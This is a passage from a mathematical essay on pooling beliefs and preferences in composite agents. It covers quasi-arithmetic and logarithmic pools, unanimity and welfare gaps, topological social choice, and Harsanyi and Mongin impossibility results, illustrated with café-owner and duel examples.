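where f is continuous and strictly increasing. One converts the numbers to another scale, averages them there and converts the result back. If f(x) is x, this is the arithmetic mean. If it is log x, it is the geometric mean, and x² gives the root mean square for positive numbers.

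The replacement condition for numbers is analogous to invariance under splitting for distributions. The geometric mean of 2, 8 and 32 is 8. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 alone is 4, and replacing both by 4 gives 4, 4 and 32, whose geometric mean is still 8. The subgroup's mean has to appear twice so that the subgroup keeps its weight. The median doesn't satisfy the condition. For example, the median of 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 is 9, but replacing the first three numbers by their median, 2, lowers the overall median to 2.

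*Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) relates these results to expected utility theory. If f is a person's utility for money, the quasi-arithmetic mean of several amounts is their certain equivalent, the guaranteed payment that the person values as much as a lottery with an equal chance of each amount. The replacement condition then means that the person values a lottery the same after any group of its prizes is replaced with copies of that group's certain equivalent.

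*N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (Kiss and Shulman, 2026) proves that continuity follows from the other conditions, so it need not be assumed. Like the original theorem, this one treats all the inputs alike, but members of a composite often have different weights.

*On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means* (Kiss and Okamura, 2026) covers unequal weights. Its main condition, bisymmetry, concerns a square array of numbers, such as sales forecasts for two products in two countries. Combining the forecasts for each product and then combining the results must give the same number as starting with each country. A function that satisfies this, increases strictly in each input and returns x when every input is x must be a weighted quasi-arithmetic mean. Its continuity follows from these conditions, and its weights are unique.

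For single numbers, recursion therefore determines the form of the mean but leaves the scale f open.

### From numbers to whole distributions

Applying a mean to each outcome separately usually gives probabilities that do not sum to one, and rescaling them can destroy the invariance. For example, one rule takes the root mean square of the members' probabilities for each outcome, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the household pools the ambitious subagent, the tired subagent and the flatmate directly, this rule gives the mixed evening a probability of 0.291. If the person's subagents pool first, the probability is 0.298.

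Power means, a family that includes the linear and logarithmic pools, generally have this fault because rescaling the subgroup's pool changes how much it contributes to the next average. The linear pool is an exception because it never needs rescaling. The logarithmic pool is another, because its rescaling factor is the same for all outcomes and cancels in the final rescaling.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* keeps the invariance for a much larger class of rules by averaging whole distributions on a new scale. It starts from a proper score, which is one that rewards honest reporting. Let G(P) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes and reports P, and let g(P) be the gradient of G, the list of rates at which G changes as each probability changes. The quasi-arithmetic pool is the distribution P that satisfies

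g(P) = β₁g(P₁) + … + βₙg(Pₙ),

where adding the same constant to every entry of g makes no difference. For the quadratic score, g(P) is 2P, so the rule is the linear pool. For the log score, g(P) is log P + 1, which gives the logarithmic pool.

These rules are recursive. On the new scale, a subgroup's pool is the weighted average of its members' values, so it can replace them in the sum without changing the total.

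They also include pools that are neither linear nor logarithmic. The spherical score is P(o) divided by the square root of ΣP(k)². When the ambitious and tired subagents have equal weight, its pool gives the mixed evening a probability of 0.323, compared with 0.320 for the linear pool and 0.500 for the logarithmic pool.

The paper then extends the theorem of Kolmogorov and Nagumo to distributions. Its basic object is a weighted forecast, a distribution together with a positive weight, which one can think of as the amount of evidence behind it. Pooling turns two weighted forecasts into one, subject to these axioms:

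- **Weight additivity:** the weight of the result is the sum of the two weights.
- **Commutativity:** the order of the two forecasts makes no difference.
- **Associativity:** pooling A with B and then with C gives the same result as pooling A with the pool of B and C.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the weights cannot make the pooled distribution jump.
- **Idempotence:** two forecasts with the same distribution pool to that distribution.
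- **Subtraction:** if A pooled with B equals A pooled with C, then B equals C.
- **Monotonicity:** with two outcomes and a fixed total weight, moving weight to the forecast with the higher probability raises the pooled probability.

Associativity lets any subgroup pool its forecasts first, so a member can itself be a group of subagents. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that, by weight additivity and idempotence, pooling m copies of a weighted forecast is the same as multiplying its weight by m.

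With three or more outcomes, one distribution is no longer simply higher than another, so monotonicity needs a more general form. The paper requires a set of anchor distributions, one for each outcome. As a distribution changes, the weights on the anchors that produce it must change in broadly the same direction. The precise condition is called cyclical monotonicity.

A pooling rule satisfies these axioms exactly when it is quasi-arithmetic. For two outcomes, the subtraction axiom follows from the others, and the proof recovers the scale g from the rule's behaviour. It fixes two anchor forecasts and finds the weight on the higher one that produces each probability in between. With anchors of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the logarithmic pool produces 0.75 when the higher anchor has a weight of 0.75, and the linear pool does so at a weight of about 0.81. Plotting the weight against the probability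 gives g, up to a choice of units. The axioms then imply that the rule pools all other forecasts by averaging them on this scale.

Every such rule corresponds to one proper score, apart from changes of unit and zero point. For a proper score to define such a rule, the average of any values of g must also be a value of g. Otherwise some groups have no distribution that solves the pooling equation. Every continuous proper score has this property when there are two outcomes, and the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores have it for any number of outcomes.

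Choosing a recursive rule of this kind therefore means choosing a score. The paper describes this choice as a judgement about how different two probabilities are. The log score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as far apart, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly equal. In a composite agent, the same judgement determines how much it matters when a member's probability for an option is close to zero. If Tom lowers his probability of curry from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool lowers the café's by less than half a percentage point, while the logarithmic pool cuts it by about two thirds.

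Idempotence is the most debatable of the axioms for beliefs, as the example of the two doctors with independent evidence shows. Multiplicative pooling is associative but not idempotent, so recursion alone does not rule it out.

Recursion rules out medians and most rescaled power means, but allows the linear, logarithmic and spherical pools. Selecting one of these requires a further axiom or, as in Lee and colleagues' work, a choice of utility function.

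## Small changes to a group: continuity, openness and near-copies

Nobody knows a drive's or a department's probabilities exactly, and they drift over time. If Ines's chance of serving curry rises from 10% to 10.1%, she and Tom should still count as a group in which both gain. Three claims about small changes are easy to confuse:

- The pooling rule is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the members' distributions or weights changes the pool only slightly.
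- The welfare gap is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in a member or in the pool changes the member's gap only slightly.
- The set of distributions with a strictly unanimous decomposition is open, meaning roughly that if one composite has a decomposition in which every member gains, so does every composite close enough to it.

Both continuity claims concern a given group. Openness concerns the composite, and requires only that some suitable group exists.

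### Continuity, and its weak spot near zero

Both pools are continuous for strictly positive distributions, but the logarithmic pool can be extremely sensitive to changes in probabilities near zero. Suppose there are two outcomes and two equally weighted members. One member gives the first outcome a probability of 0.999999 and the other gives it one in a million, so the logarithmic pool gives it 0.50. If the second member lowers its probability to one in a hundred million, the pooled probability falls to 0.09.

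Lee and colleagues prove that the welfare gap is jointly continuous in the member's distribution and the pool's. If none of a member's log-probabilities changes by more than ε, the divergence term in the gap changes by at most ε.

A small change in probability can be a large change in log-probability. Suppose the café keeps its pooled menu while Ines lowers her probability of pizza from 0.1% to one in a billion. This changes her probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, but her gap falls from +0.129 to −0.029 because the café still serves pizza on 1.1% of Saturdays. If the café recalculated its pool, pizza would almost disappear from the menu and Ines would gain 0.195.

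By continuity, Ines and Tom therefore both still gain after any small enough change in their distributions or weights. This doesn't yet show that such changes can produce every small change in the café's own distribution.

### Moving the composite and its members together

A set is open if, from any point in it, you can move a little in every direction without leaving the set. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. If the set also included 1, it would not be open, because any step upwards from 1 leads outside.

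Lee and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. By their openness theorem, if a distribution P has a strictly unanimous decomposition, so does every distribution within some positive distance of P.

The proof starts with members P₁, …, Pₙ that pool to P and all gain. For a nearby target R, it multiplies each member's probabilities by the ratio of the new pool to the old one:

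Pᵢ′(o) = Pᵢ(o) × R(o)/P(o), rescaled to sum to one.

The weights stay the same. The ratio acts like shared evidence, and it changes the pool from P to R because the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian.

The new members vary continuously with R and equal the old members when R = P. The gap is also continuous, so each member's gap is close to its old value when R is close to P. If γ is the smallest of the old gaps, then every gap stays above γ/2 for all R in some neighbourhood of P.

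The table applies this to the café, with a new target that includes more curry.

| | Usual menu | Curry | Pizza | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |
| New pool | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.010 | |
| Ratio of new to old | 0.98 | 2.76 | 0.92 | |
| Ines, adjusted | 0.761 | 0.238 | 0.001 | +0.179 |
| Tom, adjusted | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.094 | +0.033 |

Both owners still gain. The theorem doesn't give a limit on how far the pool can move before one of them stops gaining, and here that limit is close. If the target were (0.94, 0.05, 0.01), the adjusted Tom would lose 0.045. That target could still belong to the set, because another decomposition might succeed.

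This proof changes the members and keeps their weights fixed. Changing only the weights usually would not produce the target pool. For any weights on the original Ines and Tom, the probability of curry times that of pizza, divided by the square of the probability of the usual menu, is 0.00012. For the new pool in the table it is 0.00033, so no reweighting of the original pair can produce that pool. This limit matters for language models, where Lee and colleagues apply the theorem to personas whose weights change.

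It also matters which members change. Suppose Tom keeps his original distribution and Ines alone adjusts hers until the pool reaches the new target in the table. She must give curry a probability of 47%, which loses her 0.009, while Tom gains 0.0004. Openness guarantees that the shifted composite has some unanimous decomposition, but its actual members may no longer all gain.

### Composites that no willing group can form

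With two outcomes, the set of unanimous composites is empty, so the openness theorem is trivially true. With three or more outcomes, the set excludes the uniform distribution, because no member of the group gains when outcomes follow that distribution.

It also excludes a region around the uniform distribution. The gap identity implies that a member can gain only if it has more entropy than the pool. If the pool is nearly uniform, its entropy is already close to the maximum, so every gaining member would have to be nearly uniform too, and the members would all be near-copies of the pool and of one another.

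Near-copies cannot all gain there because entropy, plotted against the log-probabilities, forms a dome with the uniform distribution at the top. The logarithmic pool averages the members' log-probabilities, and the dome is at least as high at the average of several points as it is on average at those points. The pool therefore has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, so the members cannot all have more entropy than the pool.

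This region is large enough to include the composite from the evening example, (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). Its entropy is 1.040. If one of three outcomes is at least e, or 2.72, times as likely as another, the entropy is at most 1.026, so no gaining member can have probabilities that unequal. The dome extends over all the distributions that remain. If the log-probabilities change in a direction v, the curvature of the entropy is

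−Var(v) − E[(v − E v)² (log P − E log P)],

which is negative as long as no log-probability is more than 1 below its average. Each of the three pairs of subagents considered earlier for this composite had at least one loser, and this argument shows that no other choice of subagents, numbers or weights would avoid one. A person whose evenings follow this distribution cannot consist of drives that all gain by belonging.

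Lee and colleagues do not fully describe the set. It contains the café's pool but not the evening composite, which suggests that a composite usually needs one clearly dominant outcome. The calculations below make this more precise for one family of pools.

### Can near-copies all gain?

If a composite splits into exact copies of itself, every copy has a gap of zero. If varying the copies slightly could raise every gap just above zero, any distribution could pass as a unanimous group of almost identical members, and the test would mean very little.

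Lee and colleagues set out to exclude this with tilts. A tilt multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

Pᵢ(o) = P(o) exp(εhᵢ(o)) / Zᵢ.

Here hᵢ describes which outcomes member i favours more than the pool does, ε is the size of the tilt, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one. To keep the pool at P, the weighted sum of the tilts, Σ βᵢhᵢ(o), must be zero for every outcome.

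For small ε, the divergence between the pool and the member hardly matters, because it grows only with ε². The member's entropy changes in proportion to ε, so to first order

Δᵢ ≈ −ε Cov(hᵢ, log P), taken under P.

A member gains if its tilt favours outcomes that the pool considers unlikely. Such a member would be less certain alone than the group is, so joining makes its outcomes more predictable. The weighted tilts sum to zero, so the weighted first-order gains do too, and if any member has a first-order gain, another has a first-order loss.

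For example, suppose the pool is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and has two equally weighted members. One tilts the most likely outcome by +0.1 and the other tilts it by −0.1. The first has the sharper distribution and loses 0.009, while the second gains 0.009.

The theorem assumes that the covariances are not all zero. The main text omits this condition when it describes the result, and the abstract says only that the analysis "rules out trivial duplication". But if every covariance is zero, the first-order argument is inconclusive, and near-copies can succeed.

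A direct calculation with the same pool shows this. Suppose one member tilts the two rare outcomes by +0.1 and −0.1, and the other does the reverse, giving distributions of about (0.9799, 0.0111, 0.0090) and (0.9799, 0.0090, 0.0111). The rare outcomes are equally likely under the pool, so both covariances are zero. Each member gains about 0.00025 nats.

To see why, we can carry the expansion one step further. When the covariance is zero, the gap is approximately

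−ε² {Var(h) + ½ E[(h − E h)² (log P − E log P)]}.

The variance term counts against the member, because the pool differs from what the member favours. The other term can outweigh it if the members disagree mainly about rare outcomes. For this to happen, the log-probabilities of the outcomes they disagree about must average, with suitable weights, more than 2 below the pool's average log-probability. In the example, they average 4.5 below it.

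For pools of the form (1 − 2q, q, q) there is an exact condition. If two equally weighted members tilt the rare outcomes by t and −t in opposite directions, both gain whenever

(1 − 2q) log[(1 − 2q)/q] > t(eᵗ + 1)/(eᵗ − 1).

The right-hand side approaches 2 as t approaches zero and increases with t, so small tilts satisfy the condition most easily, although they produce smaller gains. The left-hand side is above 2 when the common outcome has a probability of more than about 84%, so every pool of this form above that level belongs to the unanimous set. Ines and Tom's disagreement at the café corresponds to t = 2.3, which gives a right-hand side of 2.8, below the left-hand side of 4.4.

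The rare outcomes need not be equally likely. With three or more outcomes, every pool has some direction of tilt with zero covariance, though tilting that way helps only for some pools. It helps for the target (0.94, 0.05, 0.01), where adjusting both owners left Tom with a loss. If one member tilts curry by 0.1 and pizza by −0.315 and the other does the opposite, both gain about 0.001, so that target belongs to the set after all.

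The covariance need not be exactly zero either. Suppose the pool is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and one member has tilts of +0.101 and −0.1 on the rare outcomes while the other has the reverse. The members then gain about 0.0003 and 0.0002. If both shrink their tilts to a tenth, one of them loses about 0.000002. The theorem describes what eventually happens as tilts shrink in a fixed direction, but it doesn't give a distance from the pool within which all near-copies fail.

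Most ways of making near-copies leave some member worse off, but a few benefit everyone. Two members who agree almost completely can therefore pass the strict unanimity test by differing slightly about events that rarely happen. These gains shrink with the square of the tilt, so anyone using the test to look for real cooperation could require a minimum gain rather than accept any positive one.

Small departures from exact copies cause a different problem in voting, where the copies are candidates rather than members. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under some voting rules, including instant-runoff voting, removing one clone never changes the winner, unless that clone would have won, in which case the other wins instead. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more candidates, this guarantee can fail for instant-runoff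 voting and two similar rules, however small the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two. In real elections and competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the winner.

A logarithmic pool has no such jump. If a member splits into near-copies that share its weight, the pool stays near its old value by continuity, even if the copies don't combine into exactly the original member.

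### Continuous rules need a space without holes

We have assumed that a continuous pooling rule exists, but whether one does depends on the shape of the space of things being combined. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, studied rules that are continuous, treat all members alike, and preserve unanimity. Preserving unanimity, unlike strict unanimity, doesn't require anyone to gain.

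They proved that such rules exist exactly when the space of preferences is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. A disc is contractible, but a circle is not. Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, states the technical conditions. The space must be connected and built from simple cells, with finitely many of each dimension, and the theorem is about whether a rule exists for every number of members. Such a space is contractible exactly when it has no holes.

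On a circle, a small change in one input can make the average jump. Suppose two walkers combine their preferred compass bearings by averaging the angles. This works for bearings of 10° and 20°. But if one walker prefers 10° and the other's preference shifts by 2°, from 1° to 359°, the average jumps from 5.5° to 184.5°.

No continuous rule for combining two walkers' bearings on a circle can treat the walkers alike and also adopt their bearing whenever they agree. If one walker turns through a full circle while the other stands still, continuity means that the group's bearing returns to its starting point after some whole number of turns, k. Because the rule treats the walkers alike, k is the same when the other one turns. If both turn together, the group's bearing makes 2k turns. But the walkers agree throughout, so the group must turn exactly once with them, and no whole number k satisfies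 2k = 1. Lauwers gives a version of this argument for spheres of any dimension and any number of members.

Outcome distributions avoid the difficulty because they form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points stays in the set. The equally weighted linear pool is a continuous rule of the required kind, and so is the equally weighted logarithmic pool for positive distributions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either pool. For a contractible space that is not convex, the proof averages in a larger convex set and maps the result continuously back into the original space.

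Rankings often form spaces with holes because they record which option is better but not by how much. An earlier paper by Chichilnisky, *Social choice and the topology of space* (1980), attributes the paradoxes of social choice partly to this. For example, if a person's preferences about two continuous quantities depend only on the direction in which things improve, the possible preferences form a circle, like the bearings. If everyone agrees that more of each quantity is better, only a quarter of the circle remains, which has no hole. Lauwers constructs suitable rules for this case.

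*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2001) strengthens the result by showing that a connected space with the overall shape of a finite complex is contractible if it has a rule for even one fixed number of members above one. Without the finiteness condition, some spaces with holes have such rules.

The continuity requirement is controversial. Lauwers notes that any rule counts as continuous if we treat all distinct preferences as fully separate, which may be reasonable for rankings of a few candidates. The requirement is more natural when observers can mistake one preference for a slightly different one. Estimated probabilities can be mistaken in this way, so it is fair to require a pool to be continuous.

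*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) adapts the theorem to rankings of finitely many options, with ties allowed. For three options, the six strict rankings and the six with a single tie form a circle, and for n options the rankings form a sphere of dimension n − 2. Fang replaces continuity with the condition that when members turn strict comparisons into ties, the group gains no new or reversed strict comparison. Fang proves that a rule can meet this condition, treat members alike and preserve unanimity only if every connected piece of the space of rankings is contractible, but leaves open whether contractibility is sufficient.

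Fang's spheres leave out total indifference, the ranking in which all options tie. Including it would fill the hole, because adding ties can turn every other ranking into it. The uniform distribution has the same role among outcome distributions. Removing it from the distributions over three or more outcomes would leave a hole, and no continuous rule could then both treat members alike and preserve unanimity. The logarithmic pool, for example, gives the uniform distribution when two equally weighted members have exactly opposed log utilities.

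## Members who differ in both beliefs and values

So far, one distribution has represented both what a member expects and what it wants. Suppose instead that each member has a probability pᵢ(s) for every state of the world s and a separate utility uᵢ(x) for every outcome x. An option f produces an outcome f(s) in each state, and a member ranks options by their expected utility:

Vᵢ(f) = Σ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(f(s)).

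A composite that chooses like a single agent would rank options using one probability p₀ and one utility u₀. It should also satisfy the Pareto condition, so that if every member prefers one option to another, the composite does too. These two demands are compatible when the members share their beliefs, but usually conflict when beliefs differ.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 covers members who agree on every probability. The options are lotteries, which give each outcome a known chance. Suppose the members and the composite all maximise expected utility, and the composite is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the members are. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

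u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, and so is the composite. The composite's valuation of a lottery thus depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities, and it also averages the composite's valuations. The valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

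The signs of the weights depend on the strength of the Pareto condition, as Mongin explains in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If the composite must respect only shared indifference, a weight can be negative. If it must also respect shared weak preferences, no weight is negative. The strong Pareto condition adds that the composite must strictly prefer one option to another when at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. This makes every weight positive.

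The theorem does not determine the sizes of the weights. Multiplying Ines's utility by ten changes none of her choices, but it has the same effect on the composite as multiplying her weight by ten. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem because the logarithm of a probability has a fixed scale, but when utilities are separate from probabilities, someone has to choose the scale.

Real groups may satisfy the Pareto condition only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the violations are small, the composite's utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

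### Two beliefs and two utilities

Suppose two owners, Ines and Tom, choose each Saturday evening's event after seeing how busy the afternoon was. Ines gives a busy afternoon a probability of 0.8 and Tom gives it 0.5. Ines values a jazz night at 1, Tom values a quiz night at 1, and each values the other event and an evening with no event at 0. These values don't depend on how busy the afternoon was.

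Adding the owners' expected utilities with equal weights gives each combination of afternoon and event the following value.

| | Busy afternoon | Quiet afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz night | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Quiz night | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A composite that maximises this sum hosts jazz after a busy afternoon and a quiz after a quiet one. An agent with one probability and one utility for each event could not have these preferences, because it would rank jazz and the quiz the same way in both columns.

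Other weights do not help. Mongin shows that the Pareto condition still forces V₀ to be a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂, plus a constant. If we measure all utilities from the evening with no event, every entry in the table must satisfy

p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

Adding this up over the states gives u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂, because each set of probabilities sums to one. Substituting this back gives

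a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0.

If the two utilities are not proportional, this can hold for every outcome only if both coefficients are zero. A member with a non-zero weight must then have the composite's beliefs. Since the two members' beliefs differ, only one of them can have a non-zero weight, and that member is a dictator. The strong Pareto condition requires both weights to be positive, so no composite satisfies it.

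Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an earlier impossibility in 1979. They considered procedures that work for every possible group and compute the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone and its utilities from the members' utilities alone. No such procedure can respect every unanimous strict preference unless one member dictates the probabilities. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a version for a single pair of members that doesn't assume probabilities and utilities are computed separately.

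Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, extended the result to groups of any size. The extension requires the members to be diverse in a precise sense. Their probabilities are linearly independent if no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', with negative weights allowed. Their utilities are affinely independent if the same is true of them even after adding constants. If the composite respects shared weak preferences, then:

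- linearly independent probabilities force the composite to adopt one member's utility;
- affinely independent utilities force it to adopt one member's probabilities;
- if both kinds of independence hold, it adopts both from the same member.

If the composite only has to be indifferent when all its members are, it can also adopt one member's utility function with the sign reversed, and so prefer the opposite of what that member prefers. The strong Pareto condition rules out even dictatorship, because a composite that copies the dictator is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if every other member strictly prefers the same option.

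### Which groups escape

There are two simple exceptions. Members with the same beliefs can form a composite by Harsanyi's theorem, and members with the same utility function can form one by pooling their beliefs linearly, because a weighted sum of their expected utilities is the expected utility under their linear pool.

A group can also escape even if all its members differ in both beliefs and values. Suppose Noor joins the café. She gives a busy afternoon a probability of 0.2 and likes both events equally.

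| | Probability of a busy afternoon | Value of jazz | Value of quiz | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Noor | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Composite | 0.4 | 3 | 6 | |

The weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities equals the expected utility of the agent in the last row. After a busy afternoon, for example, jazz contributes 0.8 from Ines and 2 × 0.2 from Noor. The total is 1.2, which matches the agent's 0.4 × 3. All the weights are positive, so this composite satisfies the strong Pareto condition, and its beliefs and utility differ from each owner's.

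The example works because there are only two states and three outcomes. The members' probabilities can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many states as members, and their utilities can be affinely independent only if there are more outcomes than members. A diverse group can therefore look like one agent under a coarse description of states and outcomes, and stop looking like one when a finer description reveals further disagreements.

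Another solution is to let the composite's utility depend on the state. The weighted sum of the members' expected utilities then always works, but the composite no longer has definite beliefs. The 0.8 for jazz after a busy afternoon could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 1.6, or a probability of 0.8 times a utility of 1. The composite would make the same choices either way, so its beliefs can't be separated from its values, as the members' can. Mongin therefore doubts that this solution is still Bayesian in any useful sense.

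Economists have tried to recover definite probabilities by asking how each member would choose if it had different, specified beliefs. With this extra information, the impossibility largely returns. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, find that two such agents have a Bayesian compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

Giving up expected utility also helps little. Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2006 that the full Pareto condition conflicts with much weaker standards of rationality, according to *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021). The conflict remains even if the composite need only have complete and transitive preferences and meet one of two conditions: its ranking of outcomes is the same in every state, or the prize on offer does not affect which of two events it would rather bet on.

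In some recent work, each member has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A member prefers one option to another only if every probability in its set supports the preference, and otherwise reserves judgement. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if the members' sets have no probability in common, a composite that respects all shared preferences must exclude some members. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the problem is more severe than the 2016 result suggested.

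*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a converse requirement, that the composite may prefer an option only if at least one member does. This requirement makes the composite's set of probabilities large, whereas respecting shared preferences keeps it small. A composite that meets both requirements can respect everybody's preferences only if all the members have the same single probability. If the members share a set of several probabilities, one member must still be a dictator.

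*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports a more positive result from weakening the converse requirement. The weaker version leads to rules under which some probability in the composite's set respects each combination of the members' probabilities.

### A duel that both men want

All these impossibility results assume that the composite must respect every unanimous preference. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue that it need not respect all of them.

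In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who gives himself a probability p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so each expects at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 and prefers to fight.

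Both men prefer the duel, so the Pareto condition requires the composite to prefer it too. But one man dies whoever wins, and with equal weights their utilities sum to −4 either way. A composite that adds their utilities this way would reject the duel whatever it believed about their marksmanship. If the men adopted their pooled belief, which gives each an even chance of winning, each would expect a utility of −2 and neither would fight.

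Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this kind of agreement spurious. The men disagree about what would be good and about what will happen, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should forbid it.

This is a good argument about what an outside planner should endorse, but a weaker one about which composites stay together. Each man loses 0.10 by his own estimate if the composite cancels the duel, so both would prefer to leave the composite for that morning. In this case, a composite cannot both avoid endorsing mistakes and give its members no reason to leave by their own beliefs.

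### Restricting the Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto condition only to lotteries, which they define as options for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite must be too. The duel is not a lottery, because the men disagree about who will win.

They prove that a composite satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probability is a linear combination of their probabilities. The theorem assumes that every possible event contains parts of every smaller probability.

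The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since the members agree on the probabilities in every lottery. A condition on preferences also determines how to pool beliefs, which is more surprising. The proof begins with an event E to which every member gives a probability of one half. One bet yields outcome x if E happens and y otherwise, and a second bet swaps the prizes. Every member is indifferent between the bets, so the composite must be as well. If the composite is not indifferent between x and y, it must also give E a probability of one half.

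Now suppose Ines gives two events E and F a probability of 0.3 each, Tom gives them 0.6 each, and the composite gives E a higher probability than F. Because events are finely divisible, a theorem of Lyapunov's implies that there is an event G whose probability is halfway between those of E and "not F" for each member and for the composite. Ines gives G the average of 0.3 and 0.7, and Tom gives it the average of 0.6 and 0.4, which are both one half. The composite gives G more than one half, which the previous step ruled out.

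The composite's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The usual argument for linear pooling assumes this property, called event-wise independence, but here it is derived. Lyapunov's theorem also implies that the dependence is linear. The coefficients for beliefs sum to one, but Gilboa and colleagues' theorem allows some to be negative and does not exclude dictatorship. They note that further conditions can make all the coefficients positive.

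Agreement about a probability can also be misleading. Suppose money is missing from the café's till, and the cook, the waiter or the driver took it. Ines knows that the driver was away, and assigns probability one half each to the cook and the waiter. Tom knows that the cook was away, and assigns one half each to the waiter and the driver. Both assign one half to the waiter, so every linear pool does too. But if the owners shared what they know, they would know that the waiter took the money.

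*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to restricted Pareto. It adds that the states each person rules out already reveal their private information, so a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to combine their information. The logarithmic pool does combine it in the café, where the veto effect gives the cook and the driver a probability of zero and leaves the waiter with a probability of one.

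Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, restrict the Pareto condition differently, respecting a unanimous preference only if all members could have reached it while sharing a single belief. They allow trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be mistaken, but not trade that requires incompatible beliefs, because it suggests that somebody is wrong.

The duel fails the no-betting test because no shared belief can give both men more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Suppose instead that Ines and Tom both want to run a market stall, which each thinks is worthwhile if the chance of sun is above 50%. Ines puts the chance at 60% and Tom at 90%. Because they disagree about the weather, the stall is not a lottery in the sense of restricted Pareto. It still passes the no-betting test, since both would want the stall if they shared a belief of 75%.

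The test is fairly easy to pass because nobody has to hold the shared belief. Suppose each duellist also thinks there is one chance in a million that both pistols will misfire and both men will go home as heroes, an outcome each values at 1. If both were certain of this, both would prefer the duel. The duel therefore passes the test, although each man still wants it almost entirely because he expects to kill the other.

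### A composite that updates like one agent

Restricted Pareto leads to linear pooling, so the composite's beliefs can depend on whether its members pool their beliefs before or after updating. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* treats this as a failure of rationality. A group that does not update its preferences by Bayes' rule cannot reliably carry out its plans, and a series of bets could guarantee it a loss.

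Dietrich illustrates the problem with a modified duel. The first man still values winning at 1 and losing at −5, but the second is reckless and values losing at 0. The first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man wins in the first case and the second wins in the other two. Both men then learn that the weapons are equal. The table gives their probabilities and the expected value of the duel, with the composite averaging their utilities.

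| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man, before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Second man, before | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| Linear pool, before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Logarithmic pool, before | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| First man, after | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Second man, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
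| Linear pool of the updated men | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Linear pool, formed before and then updated | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Logarithmic pool, in either order | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.01 |

The order of pooling and updating determines whether the linear composite fights. The logarithmic composite decides to fight in either order, though only just.

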